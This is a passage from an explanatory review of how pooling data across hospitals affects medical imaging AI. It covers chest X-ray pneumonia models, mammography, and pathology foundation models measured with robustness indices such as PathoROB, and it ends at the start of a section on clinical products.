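In the main experiment, Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table shows each network's AUC for detecting pneumonia in new patients.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
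| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model scored 0.931 on the combined test and 0.815 at Indiana, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when each hospital was tested separately. The combined score is higher than both because the model could also raise it by telling the two hospitals apart. At Indiana, where that was no help, the pooled model did about as well as it did within Mount Sinai, and better than either single-hospital model. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, so the pooled model's lead over the other two could be chance. These results show that pooling made the internal test misleading, but not that it made the model worse.

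### Changing only the gap in prevalence

A second experiment in the same study comes closer to showing harm. Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The third column below is calculated from the formula above, and the last two show the networks' measured AUCs.

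| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC, both hospitals together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap widened, the internal AUC rose and the AUC at Indiana fell, so a developer who chose among these five networks by internal AUC would pick the one that did worst at Indiana.

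The size of the harm is uncertain. The confidence intervals at Indiana overlap, extending about 0.09 in either direction, and the study tested for significant differences between internal and external scores, not among the external scores. Still, all four unequal cohorts did worse at Indiana than the equal one, and the number of patients or hospitals cannot explain the difference.

### What gives the hospital away

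A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image, and this is easy. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images.

The metal token that radiographers place at the edge of the image to mark left and right was a strong clue to the hospital. Cropping it out would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that subtle differences in scanning, image processing or file compression could be responsible.

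Departments within one hospital can differ in the same way. Another network sorted portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department, and made no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. A model trained only on one hospital's scans can therefore still learn a shortcut.

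Labelling also explained part of the gap in prevalence between the hospitals. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than those used for the other two datasets. The patients also differed, as most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

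### Adding a second hospital in 108 settings

Zech and colleagues pooled data from only one pair of hospitals and studied one disease. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the problem is general. The team used four public chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH collection and PadChest from Spain. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained a network on one collection and then on that collection plus a second one. Four starting collections, three additions and nine labels make 108 settings.

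The researchers tested each network on patients from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they were sick or healthy. Each network's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. This is a stricter measure than average accuracy, which can improve while the network misses nearly all the sick patients at one hospital. But the test favoured pooling, because the hospital that supplied the extra training data was always one of the two in the test.

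Worst-group accuracy nevertheless fell in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). It fell in 51% of settings when the team cut the pooled training set to the size of the original one, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

Compton and colleagues tested whether the shortcut was responsible by splitting the patients into two groups. The first group contained those whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone (the sick at the high-prevalence hospital and the healthy at the other), and the second contained everyone else. In 37 of the 47 settings where performance got worse, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second. A general reluctance to report disease would not easily produce this pattern, because the network would then have missed more sick patients and cleared more healthy ones at both hospitals.

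Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital an image came from a relatively more useful clue. For most diseases, performance fell more when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the original one. Prevalence can differ greatly between datasets. Collapsed lungs, for example, appear in 9.25% of the CheXpert images and 0.31% of the PadChest images.

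These networks were poor to begin with. Their median accuracy in the worst group of patients was 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia. Accuracy depends on the alarm threshold, and a separate threshold for each hospital might have recovered some of the loss. The 43% figure is good evidence that adding a hospital can do harm, but it is not an estimate of how often pooling would harm a carefully developed product.

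### Balancing the hospitals

The obvious remedy is to give both hospitals the same prevalence, so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. Compton and colleagues did this by removing images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower prevalence. In the invented example, hospital B has one sick patient and 80 healthy ones. To match hospital A's ratio of 9 to 20, B would have to discard all but two of its healthy patients.

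Balancing improved the pooled network in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm. The balanced network beat the network trained on one hospital in only 33 of those 45; in the other 12, it would have been better not to add the second hospital. Balancing made the network worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had already helped, probably because it discarded useful images. When the team kept the size of the training set fixed, accuracy fell in 16% of settings instead of 27%.

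Apart from losing data, balancing can fail because it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease. The hospital may still help a network interpret a particular image. For instance, a faint shadow at the base of the lung might usually indicate disease at a hospital that X-rays patients standing up, but usually be harmless at one that X-rays them in bed. A network trained on images from both could still use the hospital to interpret the shadow, even if the disease were equally common at each. The only balancing method Compton and colleagues tested was removing images. Giving some images more weight in training would avoid losing data, but they cite earlier work in which this did only about as well as removal.

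### Dataset mixing since 2025

Newer datasets and models still show differences tied to the source of the images. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, a network identified, with an F1 of 0.993, which of the same four chest X-ray collections an image came from, even though all the images showed the same view of the chest. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 153 pairs of models on 2,500 chest X-rays. How far two models agreed about an image depended more on its source dataset and view than on the patient's condition. Researchers have also looked for source-related differences in tissue slides, for instance in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025).

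The largest recent drop in performance from mixing datasets is in mammography. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with data from a Canadian screening programme in which suspicious findings are rare. They added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection and from an American collection of digitised film, neither of which contains normal screening examinations. They kept the pretrained encoder fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so only the training data changed. The AUC on Canadian test images was 0.737 with Canadian data alone, 0.644 with the Chinese cases added, 0.640 with the American cases added and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 0.66 to between 0.53 and 0.55.

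Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the harm to the shortcut, which would have been easy to learn because every added image was abnormal and the encoder's features revealed the source almost perfectly. One of their results does not fit this explanation. A model that had learned to recognise the foreign images should do very well on a test that includes foreign abnormal cases, as the pooled pneumonia model did on its combined test, but these models scored only about 0.65. Another possible cause is that each training batch held a fixed number of abnormal images, so the foreign cases displaced the subtle Canadian ones. The Canadian test set was also small, with roughly 30 suspicious examinations, or 15 if the paper's percentage is right and its count is wrong. The study gives strong reason to avoid adding only abnormal cases, but it does not establish why they did harm.

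Mixing datasets can also fail to help. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five networks on photographs of the back of the eye from three public datasets. The average AUC was 0.913 on new images from the same dataset and 0.702 on images from the others. Training on two datasets and testing on the third gave 0.695, so adding a second source did not improve performance. Stronger random colour changes during training raised the figure to 0.754 without new data.

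Two other experiments had better results. In both, the network could not learn the link between source and diagnosis during at least part of the training. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) first trained a network on NIH and CheXpert images without disease labels, then trained a pneumonia classifier on top using only NIH labels. On a third dataset, the AUC was 0.780, compared with 0.674 when the underlying network had been trained only on everyday photographs. A simple test on the network's features could still identify which of the two hospitals an image came from with 98.9% accuracy. Training the network to make the hospital harder to identify reduced this accuracy to 85.0%, but it also reduced the AUC to 0.724 and made it vary much more between runs.

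A network can therefore contain information about the hospital without its diagnoses depending on that information. The evidence that the second hospital's data helped is weaker, because Bouaziz and Chebouba did not compare their network with one pretrained on data from a single hospital. The third dataset, from a Radiological Society of North America contest, also consists of images from the NIH collection, so it is not a true external test.

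Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarMoE*, pooled images and disease labels from the four public chest X-ray collections, 873,000 images in all, and made two changes to ordinary training. First, they marked conditions that a collection had never labelled as unknown and ignored them when calculating the model's error. Ordinary pooling often treats these conditions as absent, which teaches the model that some patients who have a condition do not. Second, they gave each collection its own small add-on to the network, meant to absorb that collection's peculiarities. The add-ons are discarded after training, and only the shared part of the network makes diagnoses.

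The AUC was 2.9% to 4.6% higher than that of earlier models on three other test collections, although one was the contest dataset made of NIH images. Most earlier models had trained mainly on MIMIC-CXR, so the gain reflects both the additional images and the separate handling of sources. The result still suggests that pooling can work for diagnosis when developers know which collection each image came from and what its labels cover.

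Some shortcuts that models learn are unrelated to the hospital an image came from. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generator of altered chest X-rays to show that models, including a foundation model, give higher scores for one disease when the image shows signs of another. Training on altered images in which the two diseases no longer occur together reduced the problem. Adding data from more hospitals probably would not have reduced it, because sick people tend to have several conditions everywhere.

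### Whether many hospitals dilute the shortcut

Compton and colleagues tested only pairs of hospitals, and supporters of large shared datasets can reply that a pair is the worst case. Every difference between two hospitals, from the style of the markers to the make of scanner, coincides with the difference in prevalence. Among 50 hospitals, some with many cases and some with few would use the same scanner, so the scanner would be a weaker predictor of disease.

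Adding hospitals does not by itself weaken the shortcut of predicting disease from a patient's hospital. If five hospitals have a prevalence of 9% and five equally large ones have 1%, ranking patients by hospital still gives an AUC of 0.71, the same as with two hospitals. The shortcut weakens only if the hospitals' prevalences are closer together, or if the features that identify a hospital are harder to learn or no longer correlate with prevalence.

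The best evidence for dilution comes from brain MRI. In *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022), Svanera, Signoroni and colleagues trained a network on 1,049 scans to outline parts of the brain, varying the number of datasets the scans came from between one and 70. As the number of datasets rose, the gap in performance between internal and external tests shrank until it disappeared. The number of scans stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety. In a separate comparison, networks trained on a single dataset did significantly worse on other datasets, while those trained on 69 or 70 showed no significant gap.

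This supports the diversity claim for scanners, but it hardly tests whether models use the hospital as a shortcut. Every brain contains grey matter, so the dataset a scan comes from does not predict the answer as a hospital can predict pneumonia. The same computer program also produced the training outlines for all the datasets, which removed differences in labelling. The nearest evidence on predictions about individual patients comes from outside imaging. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which used intensive-care records, reports signs that ordinary training generalises better as more hospitals join. Settling the question for diagnosis from scans would require adding hospitals while keeping the spread in disease prevalence between them fixed, which none of these studies did.

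Adding data from more hospitals would not remove some shortcuts, because they reflect practices common to all hospitals. Doctors everywhere use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, and treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model might pass external tests at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

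### What a shared dataset has to record

Pooled experiments first need a code on every image that identifies its hospital, though the code need not reveal the hospital's name. Developers can then calculate the AUC for each hospital separately, as Zech and colleagues did when they found that a model with an overall AUC of 0.931 scored only 0.733 and 0.805 within individual hospitals. They can also use the code to balance the hospitals, to keep one out of training entirely as an external test, or to give each its own add-on, as Luo and colleagues did. *dashi* (2026), a software tool for detecting differences between datasets, comes with similar advice to check how far the sources overlap before pooling them and to validate the model on each source separately.

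To reveal the problem inside Mount Sinai, a dataset has to record the department, the scanner, whether it was portable, and how software processed the image afterwards, as well as the site. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* notes that most public datasets do not document how their images were acquired and processed. Large collections can also have uneven documentation. *nnFoundation* pooled 2.1 million three-dimensional scans from 125 sources, and the accompanying information varied by source.

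Prevalence calculated from the labels means little unless the dataset also records how each hospital chose its cases. A prevalence of 34% could describe everyone who had an X-ray, only inpatients, or a sample that researchers had enriched with sick patients. Developers need to know which it is so they can balance the training data and set the alarm threshold for ordinary use.

The labelling record should name the person or software responsible and state how uncertain findings, and conditions nobody looked for, were handled. In MIMIC-CXR, the labelling software marked one X-ray as pneumonia although its report described no sign "to suggest pneumonia". Uncertain findings were often labelled as a plain yes or no in the NIH collection, but kept as uncertain in CheXpert. If a developer pools the two without knowing this, the difference in labelling will appear as a difference in prevalence, which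 the network can exploit like any other. Some datasets may not be worth adding. Rahman and colleagues found that networks trained and tested within a fourth eye collection, G1020, did little better than chance.

*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), a checklist for surgical AI, advises researchers to make sure during data collection that features such as the instrument or device vary among both the cases with a condition and those without it. For a shared archive, this means asking each hospital for healthy scans as well as diseased ones, from the same machines and departments. If a hospital sends only its cancers, developers cannot balance its data even when good records reveal the problem, because they have no healthy cases from that hospital to compare with the cancers.

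## Comparisons of large pathology models trained on different archives

Pooling experiments like those of Zech and Compton involve a few hospitals and fairly small networks. Pathology allows comparisons on a much larger scale because companies and universities have each trained foundation models on their own archives, which range from about 12,000 to 5.5 million tissue slides. Many of these models are public, so other researchers can test them side by side.

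A slide is too large for a model to process at once, so software cuts it into small square tiles. The foundation model converts each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers then usually leave the foundation model unchanged and train a small classifier on the embeddings, for instance to find tumours. If tiles get similar embeddings because they come from the same laboratory, rather than because they show the same disease, every classifier built on that model has this weakness.

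### The robustness index

The robustness index measures whether a model groups tiles by biology or by medical centre. For each tile in a test set, a program finds the tiles with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. Suppose a tile shows a tumour and comes from hospital A, and its ten nearest neighbours are as follows:

| Neighbour shows | From hospital A | From another hospital |
|---|---|---|
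| Tumour | 4 | 3 |
| Healthy tissue | 2 | 1 |

Researchers use two versions of the index, which are easy to confuse. Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen introduced the first in 2025, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. It is the number of neighbours of the same class divided by the number from the same hospital:

(4 + 3) / (4 + 2) = 1.17

The later version belongs to PathoROB, a public set of tests. It counts only neighbours that match the tile in one respect and differ in the other:

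3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60

In both versions, the program sums the counts over all tiles before dividing. The 2025 index can exceed 1, while the PathoROB index is a fraction between 0 and 1. A model exceeds 1 on the 2025 index exactly when it exceeds 0.5 on the PathoROB index, because both require more same-class neighbours from other hospitals than other-class neighbours from the same hospital. Otherwise, neither index can be converted into the other. If the example had 40 tumour neighbours from hospital A instead of four, the 2025 index would fall to 43/42, or 1.02, but the PathoROB index would still be 0.60.

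De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 tiles of five cancer types from five medical centres, using 50 neighbours per tile. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74. When a simple classifier based on Phikon-v2 named the wrong cancer, the nearest tile of that wrong type came from the same medical centre as the misclassified tile more than 95% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. All index values below are on the PathoROB scale.

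### Twenty models and 34 medical centres

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a set of robustness tests that uses about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 types of tissue or disease. None of the 20 models tested was fully robust, and how far they fell short varied widely. The journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

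According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute several of whose researchers worked on the study, a program could identify the source hospital from a model's embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training. Zech and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in chest X-rays. Correcting the embeddings afterwards reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

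*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites the 2025 version of the study as finding indices from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. This correlation is substantial, but it leaves about half of the variation between models unexplained. In its summary of the journal version, BIFOLD reports that the best performers were larger models trained on more diverse data, and models that learn from images together with text.

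The ranking of models does not seem to be an artifact of the formula used to measure robustness. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 models and found much the same order on three datasets, with a correlation of about 0.90.

However, a robust model is not necessarily accurate. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate cancer patterns, training a simple classifier on eight slides and testing it on a ninth. Virchow2's embeddings grouped tiles by slide the least, yet its accuracy was only 47%, the same as Phikon-v2's. A small model trained only on prostate tissue reached 60%, even though its embeddings were the most reliable for identifying the slide. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine slides, all from one hospital, and always guessing the most common pattern would have scored about 46%.

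### Archive size and robustness

*HERO*, a September 2026 report from the American cancer-testing company Caris Life Sciences, lists the archive sizes of six well-known models and their robustness indices on three test sets. The test sets contain lymph nodes from breast cancer patients (Camelyon), several kinds of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), and tissue from the oesophagus (Tolkach).

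| Model | Slides in archive | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.630 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1,000,000 | 0.645 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |

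The average index rises with every increase in archive size. A line fitted to the six models against the logarithm of archive size rises by 0.22 for each tenfold increase in slides. The models differ much less on ten standard pathology tasks, where Phikon-v2 averages 0.741 and Virchow2 averages 0.786.

Most of the rise in robustness comes from the Camelyon test set, where a tenfold increase in slides is associated with a gain of about 0.45, compared with about 0.1 on each of the other two test sets. Camelyon's tissue comes from five Dutch hospitals that used three types of scanner. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles. Embeddings from the three hospitals that shared a scanner type formed a single cluster, while those from the other two hospitals formed one cluster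 each. For this model and test set, much of the difference that the index records between hospitals may therefore be due to scanners.

Archive size is also tangled up with other things. A larger archive usually contains more hospitals and scanners, and developers with more slides tend to train bigger networks with newer methods. Comparing an earlier and a later model from the same team removes some of these differences, though not all:

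- UNI2 used 3.5 times as many slides as UNI and a network about twice the size. The index rose from 0.598 to 0.757.
- Virchow2 used about twice as many slides as Virchow, in a network of the same size. The index rose from 0.815 to 0.861.
- Phikon-v2 used more than ten times as many tiles as Phikon and a network more than three times the size. The index went from 0.476 to 0.469.

The Phikon team also changed its training method, which might have cancelled out a gain from the extra tiles. Still, the lack of improvement after a tenfold increase in data is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that more data produces better models.

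### Different results from the same archive

The effect of the training method is easier to see in models that share an archive. TCGA is a public collection of tissue from more than 140 institutions, digitised by a central programme. Phikon, OpenMidnight 1.1 and Midnight-12k were all trained on TCGA slides and have indices of 0.476, 0.600 and 0.759 respectively. That spread of 0.28 is nearly three quarters of the gap between Phikon-v2 and Virchow2, whose archives differ in size by a factor of 50.

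Midnight-12k and OpenMidnight 1.1 each used roughly 12,000 slides. Some of the difference between them may come from computing time, since *OpenMidnight* (2026) reports using about 34 times fewer GPU-hours than Midnight.

Midnight-12k matches UNI2's index, though it was trained on about 3% as many slides. The line through the six models in the table gives an index of 0.37 for a model trained on 12,000 slides. Midnight-12k had an advantage on one of the three test sets, which consists of TCGA tiles. But it also scored 0.478 on Camelyon, higher than the models trained on 60,000, 100,000 and 171,000 slides.

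TCGA's many institutions might explain this success, which would favour the diversity claim over the volume claim. But variety in the archive was clearly not enough by itself, since Phikon trained on the same collection and scored 0.011 on Camelyon. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (2025) warns against concluding that small datasets are always sufficient. It interprets Midnight's result as a sign that current methods could still gain a lot from very large archives.

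### One laboratory's slides, sampled more evenly

HERO, which was trained on about 575,000 slides from a single laboratory, has an average index of 0.892. This is higher than Virchow2's average, although Virchow2 was trained on more than five times as many slides. The trend line through the other six models reaches 0.892 only at about 2.7 million slides.

HERO's developers suspect that their choice of tiles helped. In a clinical archive, common tissues and large specimens crowd out everything else. Samples from the female genital tract made up 7% of Caris's slides but 27% of its tiles, because the pieces of tissue are large. A program therefore sorted 1.13 billion tiles into 10,000 clusters by appearance and limited how many it took from each:

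q = min(n, L)

Here n is the number of tiles in a cluster, L is the same cap for every cluster, and q is the number of tiles used for training. The team set L so that the total number of training tiles was 500 million. For example, if three clusters hold 900, 300 and 60 tiles and the target is 660, a cap of 300 keeps 300, 300 and 60. The most common pattern then falls from 71% of the tiles to 45%, and the rarest rises from 5% to 9%.

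The explanation is plausible but untested, because the team did not train a version without the cap. An extra training stage designed to preserve fine detail raised the index by only 0.011. The data may also have been more varied than "a single laboratory" suggests, because a commercial testing laboratory can receive tissue from many hospitals, and Caris used three types of scanner.

HERO had the highest index in its own comparison, but that comparison left out Atlas 2, which scores higher. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 5.5 million slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic. Its indices on the three test sets average 0.928. The model with the largest archive therefore has the highest index here, but its average is 0.036 above HERO's with nearly ten times as many slides and a larger network.

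Many of these scores come from organisations with a commercial interest in them. Caris tested its own model and took its competitors' robustness scores from a leaderboard run by Waiv, which also develops pathology models. Atlas 2 comes from the Berlin company Aignostics, whose researchers helped create PathoROB. Because the tests are public, outsiders can check the scores of public models, and separate teams have obtained the same 0.47 for Phikon-v2. But developers can still train several versions of a model and publish the one that scores best.

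### Variety of tissue

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* concludes that "data diversity outweighs data volume", the strongest statement of that view. The study tested 19 models on 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer, with tasks that included predicting molecular markers and patients' outcomes. CONCH, which learns from images paired with text, performed best overall, and Virchow2 was a close second.

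That conclusion concerns a particular kind of diversity. The benchmark's supplement gives the Shannon entropy of four training archives, which is higher when an archive's contents are spread evenly over many categories. The table lists these values beside the robustness index, which was not part of that study.

| Model | Slides in archive | Entropy | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100,000 | 4.03 | 0.598 |
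| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 2.21 | 0.630 |
| Virchow | 1,500,000 | 3.31 | 0.815 |
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 3.97 | 0.861 |

The supplement also gives each archive's evenness, which is its entropy divided by the highest entropy possible for its number of categories. UNI has an entropy of 4.03 and an evenness of 0.93, so its highest possible entropy is 4.03/0.93 = 4.33, which corresponds to 2^4.33, or about 20, categories. The same calculation gives between 15 and 25 categories for the other three archives. The categories are probably tissue types, not hospitals or scanners.

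UNI had the most evenly spread archive of the four and the lowest robustness index. Training on many kinds of tissue may well help a model recognise many kinds of cancer, but it does not seem to make the model less sensitive to where a slide came from. The benchmark therefore offers little support for collecting slides from more hospitals. Even its conclusion about accuracy is uncertain, because the 19 models also differed in size and training method, and the top model was one of those that also learn from text.

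### General models that compare images

*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested 17 models with a method called MOSAIC. Each question uses three tiles. The second tile shows the same kind of tissue as the first but comes from another hospital, and the third comes from the same hospital as the first but shows a different kind of tissue. The model has to pick which of these two is biologically more similar to the first, so guessing would be right half the time.

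For pathology models, a program compared the embeddings. The study also included multimodal language models, which are general-purpose systems that accept both text and images. These models received the three images and an instruction to focus on cells and tissue structure and ignore differences in staining. The table shows the share of correct answers for nine of the 17 models on the three datasets that compare hospitals.

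| Model | Kind | Camelyon16 | TCGA | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | Pathology | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| CONCH v1.5 | Pathology | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| UNI2 | Pathology | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Midnight | Pathology | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Virchow2 | Pathology | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5, image part only | General | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 | General, multimodal | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
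| GPT-5 Nano | General, multimodal | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | General, multimodal | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

On TCGA, all five pathology models did worse than guessing, meaning they usually picked the tile from the same hospital. The best multimodal models did clearly better on TCGA and Camelyon16, but matched Virchow2 on BEETLE. GPT-5 Nano did worse than three of the pathology models on Camelyon16. When all the tiles came from one slide, the pathology models did better.

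The part of Qwen3.5 that only converts images to embeddings did no better than the pathology models, while the full system, which could compare the images in response to an instruction, did much better. This suggests that the benefit comes from comparing the images. A more detailed instruction helped modestly. Gemini 3 Flash, another multimodal model, was right 70.5% of the time on Camelyon16 with the detailed instruction and 66.8% when simply asked which tile was more similar.

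Zhang and colleagues also report that pathology models trained on more tiles did not do better, and they suspect the cause is the training objective rather than a lack of data. Five models are too few to establish this. Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, was the best pathology model on two of the three datasets and within 0.01 of the best on the third. Midnight, trained on a tiny fraction as many slides, scored slightly higher than Virchow2 on Camelyon16 but clearly lower on the other two. These results are about as consistent with a weak benefit from volume as with no benefit.

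MOSAIC and PathoROB also rank individual models differently. On Camelyon tissue, H-Optimus-0 has a PathoROB robustness index of about 0.70, well above UNI2's 0.54, but in MOSAIC it scored 0.40 and UNI2 scored 0.61. One likely reason is that PathoROB uses only a tile's nearest neighbours, while MOSAIC also compares tiles that are far apart. Neither score alone is enough for a hospital to choose between models.

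### Fine-tuning on rescanned tissue

Developers can also make a finished model more robust by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology models with the same method and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. The improvement extended to the five Camelyon hospitals, which had supplied no slides for the fine-tuning.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that the paper it criticizes had not disclosed its method or training data by September 2026. The same group published its own method, SPECTRA, with its code. The table shows both.

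| Model | Slides in original archive | Index before | After Waiv's recipe | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.622 | 0.885 | – |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

After fine-tuning, the size of the original archive makes little difference to the scores, except that Phikon-v2 scores lower. Midnight-12k, first trained on 12,000 public slides, scores level with Atlas 2, which was trained on 5.5 million. But the original Phikon still scored low on Camelyon after fine-tuning with Waiv's recipe, which raised its index only from 0.011 to 0.244.

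SPECTRA uses 91 slides from a public dataset called PLISM. One institution took thin neighbouring slices from a block containing 46 kinds of human tissue, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. Software then aligned the images so that the same spot could be found in all 91. SPECTRA trained on five of the scanners and ten of the stains, as follows:

1. The program picks two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 spots in the tissue.
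2. For each spot, it takes the tile from the first combination and measures how similar its embedding is to those of all 900 tiles from the second.
3. It adjusts the model so that the tile showing the same spot becomes more similar, and the other 899 become less similar.

All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising either is no help in finding the right one. In its basic form, the penalty for each tile is

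−ln( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

where s is the similarity to the correct tile, the sum runs over the similarities sⱼ to all the candidates, and τ is a constant, 0.07. With three candidates, a similarity of 0.8 to the correct tile and 0.6 and 0.5 to the others gives a penalty of 0.07. If the similarity to one of the wrong tiles rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the penalty is 0.70. (SPECTRA also gives extra weight to some wrong tiles and leaves out others.)

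The fine-tuned models were much better at matching tissue across the two scanners and three stains that SPECTRA had not used in training. With 256 tiles to choose from, they found the correct one on a different scanner at least 99% of the time, up from 75–98%. For a different stain, accuracy rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. Matching across stains is harder partly because neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells.

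The gains in the robustness index somewhat overstate the improvement, because SPECTRA used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Scores improved less on tests that played no part in that decision. Across 38 cancer classification tasks, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the model. Calibration got worse for four of the seven models. On one set of TCGA tasks, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by about five percentage points on average. The models may have stopped using a shortcut that had inflated their scores, or they may have lost useful information about the disease. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

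The method needs very little data, but it cannot learn without images of the same tissue taken under different conditions. This agrees with the smaller experiment by Carloni and colleagues on rescanned lung cancers. A single institution produced the whole PLISM set, so pathology departments do not have to pool their archives to obtain this kind of data. Nobody has yet shown whether a matched set from several hospitals would work better, and the SPECTRA paper lists this among its limitations.

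### Training a more robust classifier

A hospital or company that cannot alter a foundation model can still reduce the effects of scanner differences when it trains a classifier on the model's embeddings. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) added penalties for sensitivity to technical variation during this training, and tested the approach with thousands of classifiers, eight foundation models and 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients. The penalties made the classifiers substantially more robust and also more accurate, which suggests that the embeddings already contained the necessary biological information and that ordinary training used it poorly.

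A few varied slides can help even without a special penalty. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours, a rare and varied group that is difficult to collect in large numbers. Several models performed well despite changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few differently stained slides.

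## Studies of systems in clinical use

Most of the models described so far are research models. Companies often train the commercial products used in hospitals on scans from dozens of sites, so a lack of varied data should affect these products less. Studies of them show how much of the problem remains when a developer has far more data than any single hospital.

### One mammography product on three machines

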